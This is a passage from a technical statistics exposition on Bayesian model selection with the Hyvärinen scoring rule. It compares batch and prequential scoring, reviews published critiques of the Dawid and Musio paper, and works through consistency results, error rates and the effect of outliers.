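where S² is the sample variance. The right-hand side is 2.33 for 20 observations and 2.05 for 100, and it approaches 2. When the true mean is zero, the left-hand side is the square of a t-statistic with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The chance of wrongly selecting the free-mean model is about 14 per cent with 20 observations and 15.5 per cent with 100, and it rises towards 15.7 per cent. A larger sample makes this error slightly more likely.

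### Objections to the score

The journal *Bayesian Analysis* published the Dawid and Musio paper with three comments and a reply. Most of the objections concern the Hyvärinen score itself, so they apply to both batch and prequential uses of it.

Grazian, Masiani and Robert (2015), in *A discussion of "Bayesian model selection based on proper scoring rules"*, doubted that consistency is a compelling aim and objected that the score is hard to calibrate. A Bayes factor converts directly into odds, but a Hyvärinen score difference of 7 does not. Katzfuss and Bhattacharya (2015), in *Comment on Article by Dawid and Musio*, explained that the difficulty arises because a proper scoring rule stays proper when multiplied by a positive constant. If we turn score differences into probabilities for the models, the choice of constant can therefore push those probabilities towards one half or towards certainty.

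Dawid and Musio (2015), in *Rejoinder*, answered that a proper scoring rule is a loss function, and that an analyst with a decision to make should use the rule that the decision implies. This helps that analyst, but not someone who chose the Hyvärinen score only to remove a constant. Dawid and Musio largely agreed with the critics about probabilities for models. If the data are lengths, the Hyvärinen score has units of one over length squared, so its value depends on the unit of length. Changing the unit multiplies every model's score by the same factor and does not change their ranking.

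The units also explain why Grazian and colleagues, in their critique, found that the difference in scores grew about four times more slowly than the log Bayes factor. In a regression with known variance, the leading term of the difference in Hyvärinen scores is 2/σ² times that of the log Bayes factor. They used σ² = 10, which makes the ratio one fifth. With σ² = 2, the two would have grown at the same rate.

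Hans and Peruggia (2015), in *Comment on Article by Dawid and Musio*, saw no principled reason to select the model with the lower score rather than require a lead of some size. Dawid and Musio replied that it seems natural to choose the model that has predicted best so far, and that another cut-off would not affect consistency, because the difference in sequential scores grows without limit. This defence does not apply to the batch score. If we select the free-mean model only when its batch score is lower by at least 4.6, the error rate falls to 1 per cent, but it is the same at every sample size.

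Changing the units of the data doesn't affect the ranking of models, but other transformations can. Suppose the observations are positive amounts y, and the analyst can work with either y or log y. Under the logarithmic score, the choice doesn't affect the ranking because it adds the same term to every model's penalty. Under the Hyvärinen score, working with y instead of log y divides each squared difference between slopes by y², so small observations count for much more. Dawid and Musio accepted this point. An equivalent rule exists for the transformed data, but they had no definitive advice about which scale to start from. They rejected the related claim that the score depends on the reference measure used to define the density, because the formula always applies to the ordinary density.

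Even on one scale, the score gives some observations more weight than others. Real World Data Science's *Choosing the right forecast* (2023) lists it among the rules that lack local scale invariance, and notes that averaging such scores can rank forecasts in unintuitive ways. If a normal forecast has the right variance but its mean is wrong by one standard deviation, the Hyvärinen divergence is 1/σ², which is 1 when σ = 1 and 100 when σ = 0.1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is one half in both cases. In a series with calm and turbulent periods, the calm periods can therefore determine which model scores better.

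Outliers can also cause these scores to select the wrong model. Hans and Peruggia simulated 100 time series of 101 observations in which each value was half the previous one plus noise of variance 1. The rival model had weaker dependence and a noise variance of 4. Both the logarithmic and the Hyvärinen score, added up one step at a time, identified the true model in all 100 series. When Hans and Peruggia added 7 to the 50th observation of each series, both scores failed in 10 series, and the Hyvärinen score alone failed in another 40.

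The reason is easier to see by comparing the forecasts N(0, 1) and N(0, 4) for independent data from N(0, 1). Under the Hyvärinen score, the true model beats N(0, 4) by 0.56 per observation on average but loses by 44 on a single outcome of 7, so one such outlier cancels the gains from about 79 ordinary observations. Under the logarithmic score, the same outlier cancels the gains from about 56. Dawid and Musio conceded that ignoring normalising constants may conflict with resisting outliers. Some proper scoring rules are robust to outliers, but the Hyvärinen score and its relatives are not.

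### Distributions that the score cannot handle

Grazian and colleagues also pointed out that the score does not apply to the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−|x − m|/b) and has a sharp corner at its centre m. Away from m, the slope of the log density is 1/b or −1/b and the second derivative is zero, so the formula gives 1/b² wherever m is, and a larger b always scores better. The information about m is in the corner, where the second derivative does not exist. Dawid and Musio agreed that the point deserves further attention.

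The critics found a related failure in their simulations. The score often did well when they compared a gamma model with a normal. But when they generated data from a Pareto distribution and compared a Pareto model with a normal, the score did not usually select the Pareto, while the Bayes factor always did. The reply does not discuss this result, but the formula explains it. A Pareto density is proportional to x^(−α−1) above some lower limit and zero below it. Its Hyvärinen score is (α + 1)(α + 3)/x², which is positive for every outcome. A normal distribution with the sample's mean and variance has an average score of −1/σ², which is negative. The true model loses because its density drops abruptly to zero at the lower limit, which invalidates the integration by parts that makes the score proper.

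Counts and other discrete data have no derivatives, so they need a different rule. Dawid and Musio referred to a class of proper scoring rules that use ratios of neighbouring probabilities, in which a constant also cancels. Dawid, Musio and Columbu (2017), in *Bayesian Discrete Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, tried one of these rules:

S(x, P) = ½(x + 1)² [p(x + 1)/p(x)]² − x² p(x)/p(x − 1),

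without the last term when x = 0. They compared a Poisson with a negative binomial model on data with mean 10, using one-step-ahead forecasts and improper priors. The true model's average lead over 100 simulated sequences grew steadily, although in some sequences the wrong model was still ahead after 1,000 observations.

The choice among these rules remains open. Grazian and colleagues called the Hyvärinen score arbitrary. Dawid and Musio, who chose it for simplicity, had already written that they knew of no clear theoretical grounds for preferring one constant-free rule to another.

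### Simulations that seem to contradict the calculation

Grazian and colleagues also tested the batch score on seven nested regressions with zero to six coefficients. They used 100 observations, a noise variance of 10 and 1,000 repetitions, and treated the models with zero, one, three and five coefficients in turn as the true model. They showed the scores of all seven models as boxplots and reported that the method was "always able to choose the right model". Dawid and Musio replied that they should not complain if their method behaved better than expected, but that they found the result puzzling.

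If the variance is known and the priors are flat, we can calculate how often the batch score should fail in this design. Each unnecessary coefficient lowers R/σ² by the square of an independent standard normal variable and adds 2 to the penalty. The score therefore follows a random walk as we add coefficients one at a time, and standard results for random walks give the chance that some larger model scores better than the true one.

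| Coefficients in the true model | Larger candidates | Chance that a larger model beats the true one | Expected number in 1,000 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 15.7% | 157 |
| 3 | 3 | 24.0% | 240 |
| 1 | 5 | 26.5% | 265 |
| 0 | 6 | 27.1% | 271 |

These figures are exact and do not depend on the values of the regressors. Even in the most favourable case, the chance of no such error in 1,000 datasets is about 10⁻⁷⁴. If the simulation used the formula for the batch score, the method cannot have chosen correctly every time.

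The boxplots probably explain the discrepancy. They show how each model's score varies across the 1,000 datasets, but selection depends on which model has the lower score within each dataset. When the true model has five coefficients, its batch score averages −9.5 and the six-coefficient model's averages −9.4. This is the order a proper scoring rule should ensure, so batch scoring appears to succeed in the plot. But the boxes, which cover the middle half of each model's scores, are each about 1.9 tall and almost coincide, and they don't show that the larger model had the lower score in about 157 of the datasets. A count of how often each model had the lowest score would have resolved the discrepancy, but Grazian and colleagues did not give one.

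They also reported that the method chose the right model with growing certainty as the sample increased, and they plotted score differences for samples of up to 1,000 observations. In one comparison, each model had a single regressor that the other lacked. In the other, the models had three and six coefficients, and the larger one was true. Neither comparison tested a true model against a larger one that contained it, so neither could reveal the error.

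## Why does adding up one-step-ahead scores select the right one?

When the true mean is zero, the zero-mean model leads by an average of only 1 under batch scoring, and random variation leads to the wrong model being selected in about one dataset in six at every sample size. With summed one-step-ahead Hyvärinen scores, the average lead is 2.9 after 10 observations, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000. This lead grows without limit while the random variation around it stays small, so the probability of selecting the wrong model tends to zero.

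### Divergence plus luck

Let P be the true distribution of the whole sequence and Q a rival. Write Pᵢ and Qᵢ for their forecasts of observation i, given the same earlier data. After n observations, P leads by

gap = [S(x₁, Q₁) − S(x₁, P₁)] + … + [S(xₙ, Qₙ) − S(xₙ, Pₙ)].

Just before observation i arrives, the two forecasts can no longer change, and xᵢ is about to come from Pᵢ. The expected value of bracket i is therefore S(Pᵢ, Qᵢ) − S(Pᵢ, Pᵢ), which is the divergence D(Pᵢ, Qᵢ). Under a proper scoring rule it is never negative, whatever the earlier data were. Dawid and Musio use this to split the gap in two:

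gap = [D(P₁, Q₁) + … + D(Pₙ, Qₙ)] + Uₙ.

The accumulated divergence never decreases. Uₙ is the running total of each bracket minus its expected value. This makes it a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value, given everything so far, is its current value. A gambler's winnings in a fair game are the usual example. Uₙ starts at zero and averages zero, although it can move far from zero in any one dataset.

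With independent data from N(0, 1) and a rival that always forecasts N(0, 4), as before, the Hyvärinen divergence is 0.56 per observation and the surprise has a standard deviation of 1.33. The true model leads by about 56 after 100 observations, with a standard deviation of 13, and by about 5,600 after 10,000, with a standard deviation of 130. The accumulated divergence grows in proportion to n, while the martingale's standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n.

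Dawid and Musio explain why the logarithmic and Hyvärinen scores end up favouring the same model when two normal models have equal means and different variances, as these two do. Under both rules, the true model gains on average with each observation, whichever model is true. This holds even though the logarithmic and Hyvärinen gaps, after rescaling, still differ by a fixed amount per observation, so their totals drift apart without limit. For example, if the models are N(0, 1) and N(0, 4) and N(0, 1) is true, it gains an average of 0.32 per observation under the logarithmic score and 0.56 under the Hyvärinen score. If N(0, 4) is true, its average gains are 0.81 and 2.25.

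The gap minus its accumulated conditional expectation is a martingale even if neither forecaster is right. In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) use this to build confidence intervals that hold at every sample size simultaneously, for any two forecasters and with no assumptions about how the outcomes arise. They applied the intervals to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019 and found that probabilities based on Las Vegas betting odds had been better on average than those of the website FiveThirtyEight. Their main theorems need bounded scores, which rules out the Hyvärinen score of a normal forecast. When neither forecaster is the true model, the expected brackets can be negative, so the accumulated expectation may fall as well as rise.

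### When the divergence wins

The accumulated divergence never falls, but it can level off. For the summed scores to select the true model, the divergence must grow without limit and faster than the martingale.

Dawid and Musio's condition for unlimited growth is that P and Q are *mutually singular*, meaning that some event defined on the whole infinite sequence has probability 1 under P and probability 0 under Q. In the running example, that event is "the running mean converges to zero", which is certain under the zero-mean model. Under the free-mean model with a N(0, τ²) prior, the running mean converges to θ, and this prior gives probability zero to θ = 0. The same reasoning works for the flat prior if we start after the first observation, when the posterior is proper.

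The free-mean models with τ = 1 and τ = 10 are not mutually singular. Both allow every value of θ, so even an infinite sequence would not be enough to tell which prior produced it. The accumulated divergence between the two models stays finite.

Singularity is a property of the two sequences, and the scoring rule must also register it. Dawid and Musio measure the difference between forecasts by the *Hellinger distance* H, where

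H²(P, Q) = 1 − ∫ √(p(x) q(x)) dx.

H² is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means δ apart, it is 1 − exp(−δ²/8). Their lemma states that if P and Q are mutually singular, and if for some constant c > 0

D(Pᵢ, Qᵢ) ≥ c × H²(Pᵢ, Qᵢ) at every step i,

then the accumulated divergence tends to infinity with probability 1 under P. The proof is short, because a 1977 theorem of Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryayev shows that the squared Hellinger distances between the forecasts of mutually singular sequences add up to infinity.

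For normal forecasts with variance 1, the Hyvärinen divergence is δ², which is at least 8H². For normal forecasts in general, Dawid and Musio show that it is at least 2/σ² times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where σ² is the variance of the rival's forecast. A suitable c therefore exists if the rival's forecast variances are bounded above. Dawid and Musio state the condition as variances bounded away from zero, but their inequality requires an upper bound. For example, suppose that at step i both forecasts have standard deviation i and their means are one standard deviation apart. The two joint distributions are mutually singular, and the variances are bounded away from zero. But the divergence at step i is 1/i², and these terms sum to less than 1.65 however long the sequence runs.

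The martingale must also stay small compared with the divergence. If the surprises are all of similar size, the law of the iterated logarithm, a classical result on how far random sums can stray, limits Uₙ to the order of √(n log log n). That is enough when the divergence grows like n. Laws of large numbers lead to the same conclusion under other conditions. *Prequential posteriors* (Sinha Roy, Everitt and colleagues, 2025) uses one that Skouras and Dawid proved for models with an adjustable parameter. If the parameter space is compact and the losses vary smoothly and do not grow too fast, the average one-step-ahead loss approaches its average conditional expectation at all parameter values simultaneously, even if the observations depend strongly on the distant past.

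This works only if the expectations are conditional on the past. In an example that Sinha Roy and colleagues take from Skouras and Dawid, each observation is the sum of fresh noise and a shared random offset X₀. As observations accumulate, the constant forecast with the lowest average squared error approaches X₀, which also minimises the conditional expected loss. The unconditional expected loss is lowest at zero, because it averages over all possible values of X₀, whose mean is zero.

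These results do not settle the choice between two nested models that both contain the truth. The average divergence per observation then tends to zero, so a law of large numbers gives a tie, and a bound of order √(n log log n) is far too loose for a divergence that grows only like log n. In the running example, with the true mean at zero, the divergence at step i is

D(Pᵢ, Qᵢ) = [1 + (i − 1)² x̄²ᵢ₋₁] / i²,

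where x̄ᵢ₋₁ is again the mean of the first i − 1 observations. Its average over datasets is exactly 1/i. The surprises shrink too, and the variance of Uₙ grows like 4 log n. The divergence eventually wins, but slowly. After 1,000 observations it averages 6.5, while Uₙ has a standard deviation of about 5. The gap itself varies much less than Uₙ, because datasets with unusually large divergences tend to have unusually unfavourable surprises. A direct calculation therefore gives a much sharper answer than the general argument.

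### The correction in the normal linear model

The calculation starts from the normal linear model with p regressors, known variance σ² and a flat prior on the coefficients. The mean of the forecast for observation i is the least-squares prediction from the earlier observations, and the variance is k²σ². The factor k² is greater than 1 because the coefficients have to be estimated. In the free-mean model, k² = i/(i − 1).

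Divide each forecast error by its own k and call the result Wᵢ. If the model is true, the Wᵢ are independent draws from N(0, σ²), and their squares add up to the residual sum of squares R. The batch score (R − 2νσ²)/σ⁴, where ν = n − p, is therefore a sum of terms, one for each forecast:

batch term = (Wᵢ²/σ² − 2) / σ²

one-step-ahead score = batch term / k².

For the observations 0.5, −0.3 and 1.0, the free-mean model's scores are as follows.

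| Observation | W² | k² | Batch term | One-step-ahead score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = −0.3 | 0.32 | 2 | −1.68 | −0.84 |
| x₃ = 1.0 | 0.54 | 1.5 | −1.46 | −0.97 |
| Total | | | −3.14 | −1.81 |

The zero-mean model has no coefficient to estimate, so k² = 1 throughout and it scores −4.66 under both scoring methods. It leads by 1.52 under batch scoring and by 2.85 under prequential scoring.

Since k² tends to 1, it is tempting to conclude that the two totals must agree in large samples, and that prequential scoring must then be as inconsistent as batch scoring. Dawid and Musio raise this paradox and resolve it. A batch term averages −1/σ² if the model is true, so dividing by k² raises the score at step i by (1 − 1/k²)/σ² on average. The quantity 1 − 1/k² is the *leverage* of observation i, which measures how strongly that observation pulls the fitted line towards itself. The leverages of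 any i observations add up to p, so if the regressors behave like a random sample, the latest observation has a leverage of about p/i. The corrections then add up to about

(p/σ²) × [1/(p + 1) + 1/(p + 2) + … + 1/n] ≈ p log n / σ².

The corrections tend to zero, but their sum grows without limit. The variance of that sum stays bounded because its terms are of order 1/i², which add up to a finite total.

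After 1,000 observations, the free-mean model's batch score averages −999 and its prequential score averages −992.5. The difference of 6.5 is less than 1 per cent of either score, but it is large for model selection, which depends on the difference between two models' scores. That difference can be only a few units when both models are true. If two true models have p₁ and p₂ parameters, with p₁ smaller, the gap between their batch scores stays bounded. After n observations, the prequential scores add a lead for the smaller model of about (p₂ − p₁) log n / σ².

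If the rival has the wrong variance, its deficit grows in proportion to n, and the logarithm hardly matters.

### The running example worked exactly

We can now write down the exact gap between the zero-mean and free-mean models. The free-mean model has no proper forecast for the first observation, but a constant density has zero slope, so its Hyvärinen score is 0. This is also the free-mean model's batch score for a single observation. Dawid and Musio suggest adding such a batch score for the opening observations that the largest model cannot forecast. With the first observation included for both models, the gap in favour of the zero-mean model is

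2 − nx̄² + (2 − W₂²)/2 + (2 − W₃²)/3 + … + (2 − Wₙ²)/n.

The part 2 − nx̄² is the batch gap, and each later term is the correction for one forecast. If the true mean is zero, nx̄² and every Wᵢ² average 1, so the average gap is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

The average is 2.9 for 10 observations, 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000. If scoring starts at the second observation for both models, the average is exactly 1 lower and grows at the same rate.

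We can approximate the error rate by holding the sum of corrections at its average and letting only nx̄² vary, although the corrections vary too. The free-mean model then scores better when nx̄² exceeds 3.9 for 10 observations, 6.2 for 100 and 8.5 for 1,000. We can also compute the exact error rate, because √n × x̄ is independent of all the Wᵢ. An error occurs when V₁² + V₂²/2 + … + Vₙ²/n is more than twice its average, where the Vᵢ are independent standard normal variables. The fourth column gives the probabilities, computed by numerical integration.

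| Observations | Average lead of the zero-mean model | Error rate, corrections held at their average | Error rate, exact | Error rate, batch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 4.7% | 6.5% | 15.7% |
| 100 | 5.2 | 1.3% | 1.8% | 15.7% |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 15.7% |

The approximation is about a quarter too low, but it falls at the right speed, roughly like 1/√n.

The proof of consistency uses only the average and variance of the gap. The variance is at most 2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/3, or about 3.3, at every sample size, so the standard deviation never exceeds 1.82. Because the average grows without limit while the standard deviation stays bounded, the probability that the gap is negative tends to zero.

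The two scores also behave differently when an analyst recomputes them after every new observation. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the highest peaks of nx̄² grow like 2 log log n, so they keep crossing the batch threshold of 2 and the batch score keeps switching between models. The prequential threshold grows like log n and eventually stays above the peaks, after which the analyst always selects the zero-mean model.

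When the true mean is θ ≠ 0, the corrections have the same distribution, because θ cancels from the difference between xᵢ and the earlier mean. But nx̄² now averages 1 + nθ². On average the free-mean model leads by

nθ² − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n),

which is eventually close to nθ². If θ = 0.3, this lead becomes positive at about 50 observations and reaches 3.8 at 100 and 82.5 at 1,000. If θ = 0.1, it becomes positive only at about 715 observations.

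The growing threshold makes small effects harder to detect. With θ = 0.3 and 100 observations, the prequential score selects the free-mean model in about 70 per cent of datasets, compared with 94 per cent for the batch score and 80 per cent for the Bayes factor with τ = 1.

### A growing charge for each parameter

Shao and colleagues rewrite the prequential Hyvärinen score so that each one-step-ahead score is a measure of fit plus a penalty for an extra parameter. The fit is the score of the model's individual distributions, averaged over the posterior that includes the current observation. The penalty is the variance, under the same posterior, of the slope of the log density at that observation. In the free-mean model, the slope at xᵢ is θ − xᵢ, and the posterior variance of θ after i observations is 1/i, so the penalty is 1/i. If the true mean is zero, the fit averages −1, the same as the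 zero-mean model's score. The zero-mean model's average lead therefore comes entirely from the free-mean model's remaining uncertainty about θ.

Coding theory has a similar result for the logarithmic score. *Minimum description length* chooses the model that compresses the data best, and one way to compress data is to forecast each observation from the earlier ones. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* considers a forecaster who plugs the current best estimate of the parameters into the model. This forecaster's accumulated logarithmic penalty is that of the best parameter values in hindsight, plus (k/2) log n, plus a bounded remainder, where k is the number of parameters. The cruder forecaster in the running example announces N(x̄ᵢ₋₁, 1). Its expected loss relative to the truth at step i is 1/(2(i − 1)), and these losses add up to about ½ log n.

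The Hyvärinen score's penalty of log n per parameter is twice the Bayes factor's ½ log n. But for variance 1, the Hyvärinen divergence is also twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the evidence for a nonzero mean doubles too. Under either score, nθ², where θ is the true mean, has to exceed roughly log n for the free-mean model to score better.

The penalty depends on the kind of parameter. Dawid and Musio calculate that making σ² unknown adds about 2 log n / σ² to the prequential Hyvärinen score, twice the penalty for a regression coefficient. They describe this calculation as indicative rather than fully rigorous. The penalty for σ² cancels in comparisons where every candidate has an unknown variance.

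The penalty also depends on how the variance of the data compares with the model's variance. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) reports that the formula for plug-in forecasts holds only on average and only if the data come from the model. Otherwise, the penalty is multiplied by the ratio of the true variance to the model's variance. If the data come from N(0, 4) and the model has variance 1, the penalty for plug-in forecasts is 2 log n instead of ½ log n.

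Under the prequential Hyvärinen score, excess variance has the opposite effect. If the data come from N(0, v) while both models assume variance 1, the same calculation as before gives an average lead for the zero-mean model of

(2 − v) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n).

The lead of the N(0, 1) model shrinks as v rises above 1 and becomes negative when v is greater than 2. With v = 4 and 1,000 observations, the free-mean model is ahead by about 15 on average, even though the true mean is zero. Its forecasts are slightly wider than N(0, 1), and with data this scattered, the extra width improves the score by more than the uncertainty about θ worsens it. This does not contradict the consistency result, because both models are false here, but it shows that the score can favor an unnecessary parameter when the models badly understate the variance. The Bayes factor penalizes the extra parameter by ½ log n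 whatever the variance of the data.

When the assumed variance is right, the difference between prequential and batch scoring comes from how much data each forecast uses. The batch score uses nearly all the data for every forecast, and its total penalty for an unnecessary parameter is 1. Prequential scoring forecasts observation i from only the observations before it, and the penalty at that observation is 1/i. The penalties are largest for the early forecasts, which use very little data. The first 23 observations account for half of the average lead that the zero-mean model has after 1,000. Later penalties shrink, but each tenfold increase in the data still adds about 2.3 to the total.

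## In which cases is consistency proved, and in which only expected?

We could prove consistency for the zero-mean and free-mean models because both are normal, which let us write down the mean and variance of the difference between their scores. Few other comparisons allow this, and the support for consistency ranges from theorems to simulations. The table lists the main results for prequential scoring. In the linear models, p₁ and p₂ are the numbers of coefficients in the smaller and the larger model.

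| Comparison | Lead of the right model after n observations | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Zero mean against free mean | log n if θ = 0, nθ² if not | Proof by direct calculation, Dawid and Musio |
| Normal linear models, known variance, both true | (p₂ − p₁) log n / σ² | Calculation that assumes well-behaved regressors, Dawid and Musio |
| Normal linear models, unknown variance, both true | (p₂ − p₁) log n / σ² | Argument with gaps, Dawid and Musio |
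| Independent continuous data, one model closer to the truth | Proportional to n | Theorem with strong conditions, Shao and colleagues |
| State-space models, one model closer to the truth | Proportional to n | Theorem that assumes the posterior concentrates, Shao and colleagues |
| Other nested models, both true | log n | Conjecture, Shao and colleagues |
| Poisson against negative binomial counts | Proportional to n | Simulation, Dawid and colleagues |

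### When one model is closer to the truth

The first theorem of Shao and colleagues concerns independent observations from a distribution P that need not belong to either model. As the data accumulate, each model's posterior concentrates at a single parameter value θ*. Write D(P, M) for the Hyvärinen divergence of model M's distribution at θ* from P. Then, with probability one,

(score of M₂ − score of M₁) / n → D(P, M₂) − D(P, M₁).

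If M₁ is closer to P, the limit is positive. M₁'s lead then grows in proportion to n, and M₁ has the lower score at every sample size from some point on. A true model has D = 0, so its score eventually stays below that of any false model.

The proof first splits each one-step-ahead score into a measure of fit and a penalty. The penalty is a posterior variance, which tends to zero as the posterior narrows, so its average over n observations also tends to zero. The fit approaches the score of the single distribution at θ*, and the average of that score converges to its expected value by the law of large numbers.

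Most of the conditions are mild. The densities must be smooth, the posterior must concentrate, the expected score at θ* must be finite, and the boundary terms in the integration by parts must vanish. Two conditions are much stronger. Near θ*, a small change in θ may shift any observation's score by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The posterior average of the score's absolute value raised to some power above one must also stay below a single bound for all observations.

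The free-mean model meets neither of these two conditions. Its score at x is (x − θ)² − 2, which changes with θ at the rate 2|x − θ|, and this rate is unbounded over an infinite sequence of normal observations. A Student t distribution with an unknown centre meets both, because the derivatives of its log density are bounded. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong and suspect that the result holds more widely. Direct calculation confirms that it holds for normal models.

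Shao and colleagues' second theorem extends the result to state-space models, in which a hidden state changes over time and each observation depends on the current state. The observations may now depend on one another, but they must come from a stationary and ergodic process, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time and can be learned from one long series. The influence of each model's starting state must also fade quickly. The score of an observation given its finite past then becomes indistinguishable from its score given an infinite past, and averages of the infinite-past scores converge. Shao and colleagues knew of no general proof that posteriors concentrate in state-space models that may be false, so they assume it.

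### When every candidate is false

The two theorems also cover the case where neither model is true. To illustrate the first, Shao and colleagues compared the two non-nested models introduced earlier, a normal with variance 1 and unknown mean, and a normal with mean 0 and unknown variance. They generated 1,000 observations in each of four settings and estimated the scores five times with a simulation algorithm that used 1,024 random parameter values, or particles. The limits can be computed exactly. Positive numbers in the table favour the unknown-mean model.

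| Data | True model | Hyvärinen gap per observation | Logarithmic gap per observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(1, 1) | Unknown mean | +0.5 | +0.35 |
| N(0, 5) | Unknown variance | −3.2 | −1.20 |
| N(4, 3) | Neither | −1.05 | +0.47 |
| N(0, 1) | Both | 0 | 0 |

In the first two settings, the estimated gaps grew linearly with these slopes, and both scores selected the true model. In the third, the two scores selected different models. After 1,000 observations, the unknown-variance model led by about 1,050 under the Hyvärinen score and trailed by about 470 under the logarithmic score, and the disagreement grows with more data. Shao and colleagues had not encountered such a case in applications.

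The disagreement arises because the Hyvärinen score penalizes forecasts that are too narrow much more than forecasts that are too wide. Against N(4, 3) data, the best unknown-mean forecast, N(4, 1), has the right mean but too small a variance, and its divergence is 1.33. The best unknown-variance forecast, N(0, 19), has the wrong mean and more than six times the true variance, but its divergence is only 0.28. As a forecast widens without limit, its divergence approaches 0.33, the value for a flat density. A flat density therefore scores better than N(4, 1), although under the logarithmic score it would do worse than any proper forecast. A normal forecast with variance 1 and the right mean scores worse than a flat density whenever the true variance exceeds 2. The same threshold appeared in the running example, where the free-mean model won once the variance of the data exceeded 2, even though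 their mean was zero.

In the theorem, each model's posterior concentrates on the distribution closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the score compares these distributions by their Hyvärinen divergence. A false model can therefore score worse than its rival even though it contains a distribution with a lower Hyvärinen divergence than the rival's, because its posterior concentrates on a different one. In the four normal settings, the same member of each family minimizes both divergences, so this problem does not arise.

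### Outliers and the cut-off

A single outlier made the Hyvärinen score fail in half of the time series that Hans and Peruggia simulated, because the loss it caused almost exactly cancelled the true model's gains. The true model gains 0.576 per forecast on average, or about 58 over the 100 forecasts. It loses about 46 when the outlier arrives and another 12 at the next step, because it uses the outlier to make that forecast. Which model is selected therefore depends on chance. Under the logarithmic score, the gains are about 34 and the loss about 24, so the true model stays ahead in most series.

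In their rejoinder, Dawid and Musio noted that the outlier affected only two of the 100 terms. A single outlier does not prevent consistency. With 201 observations and the same outlier, the true model would lead by about 57 on average. But if outliers make up a constant proportion of the data, neither candidate is true. If they are frequent enough to outweigh the ordinary observations, the score selects the model with the larger variance however much data the analyst collects.

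Hans and Peruggia object to selecting whichever model has the lower total Hyvärinen score because this rule lacks the justification it has under the logarithmic score. There, it is the best decision for a Bayesian who gives the two models equal prior probability and considers both possible mistakes equally bad. When the two forecasts have the same constant variance σ² at every step, both scores select the same model, because the Hyvärinen gap between the models is exactly 2/σ² times the logarithmic gap. For other cases, Dawid and Musio pointed to the extensive theory of empirical risk minimisation, the machine-learning practice of choosing whatever has had the lowest loss so far.

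Their further reply, that any fixed cut-off preserves consistency, is correct but less reassuring when both models are true. In the running example with a zero mean, an analyst who required a lead of 10 before accepting the zero-mean model would need about 12,000 observations for the average lead to reach 10.

### Two true models: what the theorems leave open

The first theorem covers the nested case only when the true mean is nonzero. If the true mean is 0.3, for example, only the free-mean model contains the truth, and its lead per observation tends to 0.09. If the true mean is zero, both models contain the truth, so both divergences are zero and the lead per observation tends to zero.

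A limit of zero for the gap divided by n does not determine which model wins, because the gap might grow like log n, stay bounded, or favor the wrong model. In the running example, the batch gap divided by n also tends to zero, yet batch scoring is inconsistent. When both models are true, the theorem's conclusion is therefore not enough to show whether a score is consistent, and researchers have to study the gap without dividing by n.

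Dawid and Musio did this for linear models in the calculation described in the previous section. When the variance is known, the mean and variance of the gap depend only on the leverages, so the rate depends on their assumption that the regressors look like a random sample.

If the regressor is instead time itself, the newest observation always lies at the edge of the data, and its leverage is about 4/i for a straight line, compared with 1/i for a constant. The smaller model's lead is about 3 log n/σ² instead of log n/σ², so selection is still consistent. But if a regressor shrinks like 1/i, even an infinite sequence holds only a limited amount of information about its coefficient, so the lead stays bounded and no method can be consistent.

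With unknown variance, Dawid and Musio expand each score as a power series in the error of the variance estimate and drop the small remainders. They bound each remainder separately, which does not by itself bound their sum, and this is one reason why the argument is only indicative. The average can, however, be found exactly. The newest squared error's share of the residual sum of squares is independent of that sum, and this gives an expected score at step i of

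−[1 − 2/(ν − 2)] / (k²σ²), where ν = i − p is greater than 2.

The extra penalty for not knowing the variance is therefore 2/((ν − 2)k²σ²), which adds up to about 2 log n/σ², as Dawid and Musio found. They argue that the random variation around this average is at most of order √log n. If that is right, the smaller true model has the better score in the long run, because log n grows faster than its square root.

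### The conjecture for other nested models

Shao and colleagues expect the same pattern in nested models generally. Each one-step-ahead score includes a penalty, the posterior variance of the slope of the log density at the new observation. They reason that this penalty is negligible when the divergences differ but decides the comparison when they are equal.

A rough calculation gives its size. After t observations, the posterior variance of a single parameter θ is about 1/(t × I), where I is the *Fisher information*, the amount that one observation reveals about θ. The penalty at step t is then about c/t, where

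c = average of (rate at which the slope changes with θ)² / I.

The penalties add up to about c × log n. For an unknown normal mean, the slope −(x − θ)/σ² changes with θ at the rate 1/σ² and I = 1/σ², so c = 1/σ². For an unknown normal variance, c = 2/σ². Both values match Dawid and Musio's results. With several parameters, matrices replace these quantities, and enlarging a regular model always increases c. When two nested models are both true, the smaller model's lead should therefore grow like log n.

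The formula also applies to the fourth normal setting above, where both models are true and each has one unknown parameter. Shao and colleagues reason that neither model prevails, because the models have equal limits and equal numbers of parameters. But the Hyvärinen score does not simply count parameters, since c is 1 for the unknown mean and 2 for the unknown variance. The prequential Hyvärinen score should therefore slowly come to favour the unknown-mean model, by an amount that grows like log n and is roughly 7 after 1,000 observations. Under the logarithmic score, each parameter adds a penalty of ½ log n, so neither model gains a growing lead.

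Turning this calculation into a theorem requires the posterior variances to follow c/t so closely that the accumulated errors stay small compared with log n, whereas the first theorem only needed them to tend to zero at any speed. A proof must also show that the fluctuations in the fit terms, which are of order √n in each model, nearly cancel between the two models. Shao and colleagues note that this would require finer results on how the posterior approaches a normal distribution.

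Their own test of a nested case beyond the normal models used a simulated series of 1,000 financial returns. The smaller model has five parameters and one random process driving the volatility of the returns, while the larger has seven parameters and two such processes. The data were generated from the smaller model, and both the Hyvärinen and the logarithmic scores selected it, although the Hyvärinen estimates were noisier, especially around two extreme returns. This evidence is encouraging but limited to one series. The reasoning above also doesn't cover this case, because the smaller model sits at the edge of the larger one's parameter space. There the second process has no weight, so its speed has no effect on the data and the posterior for that speed cannot narrow around a true value.

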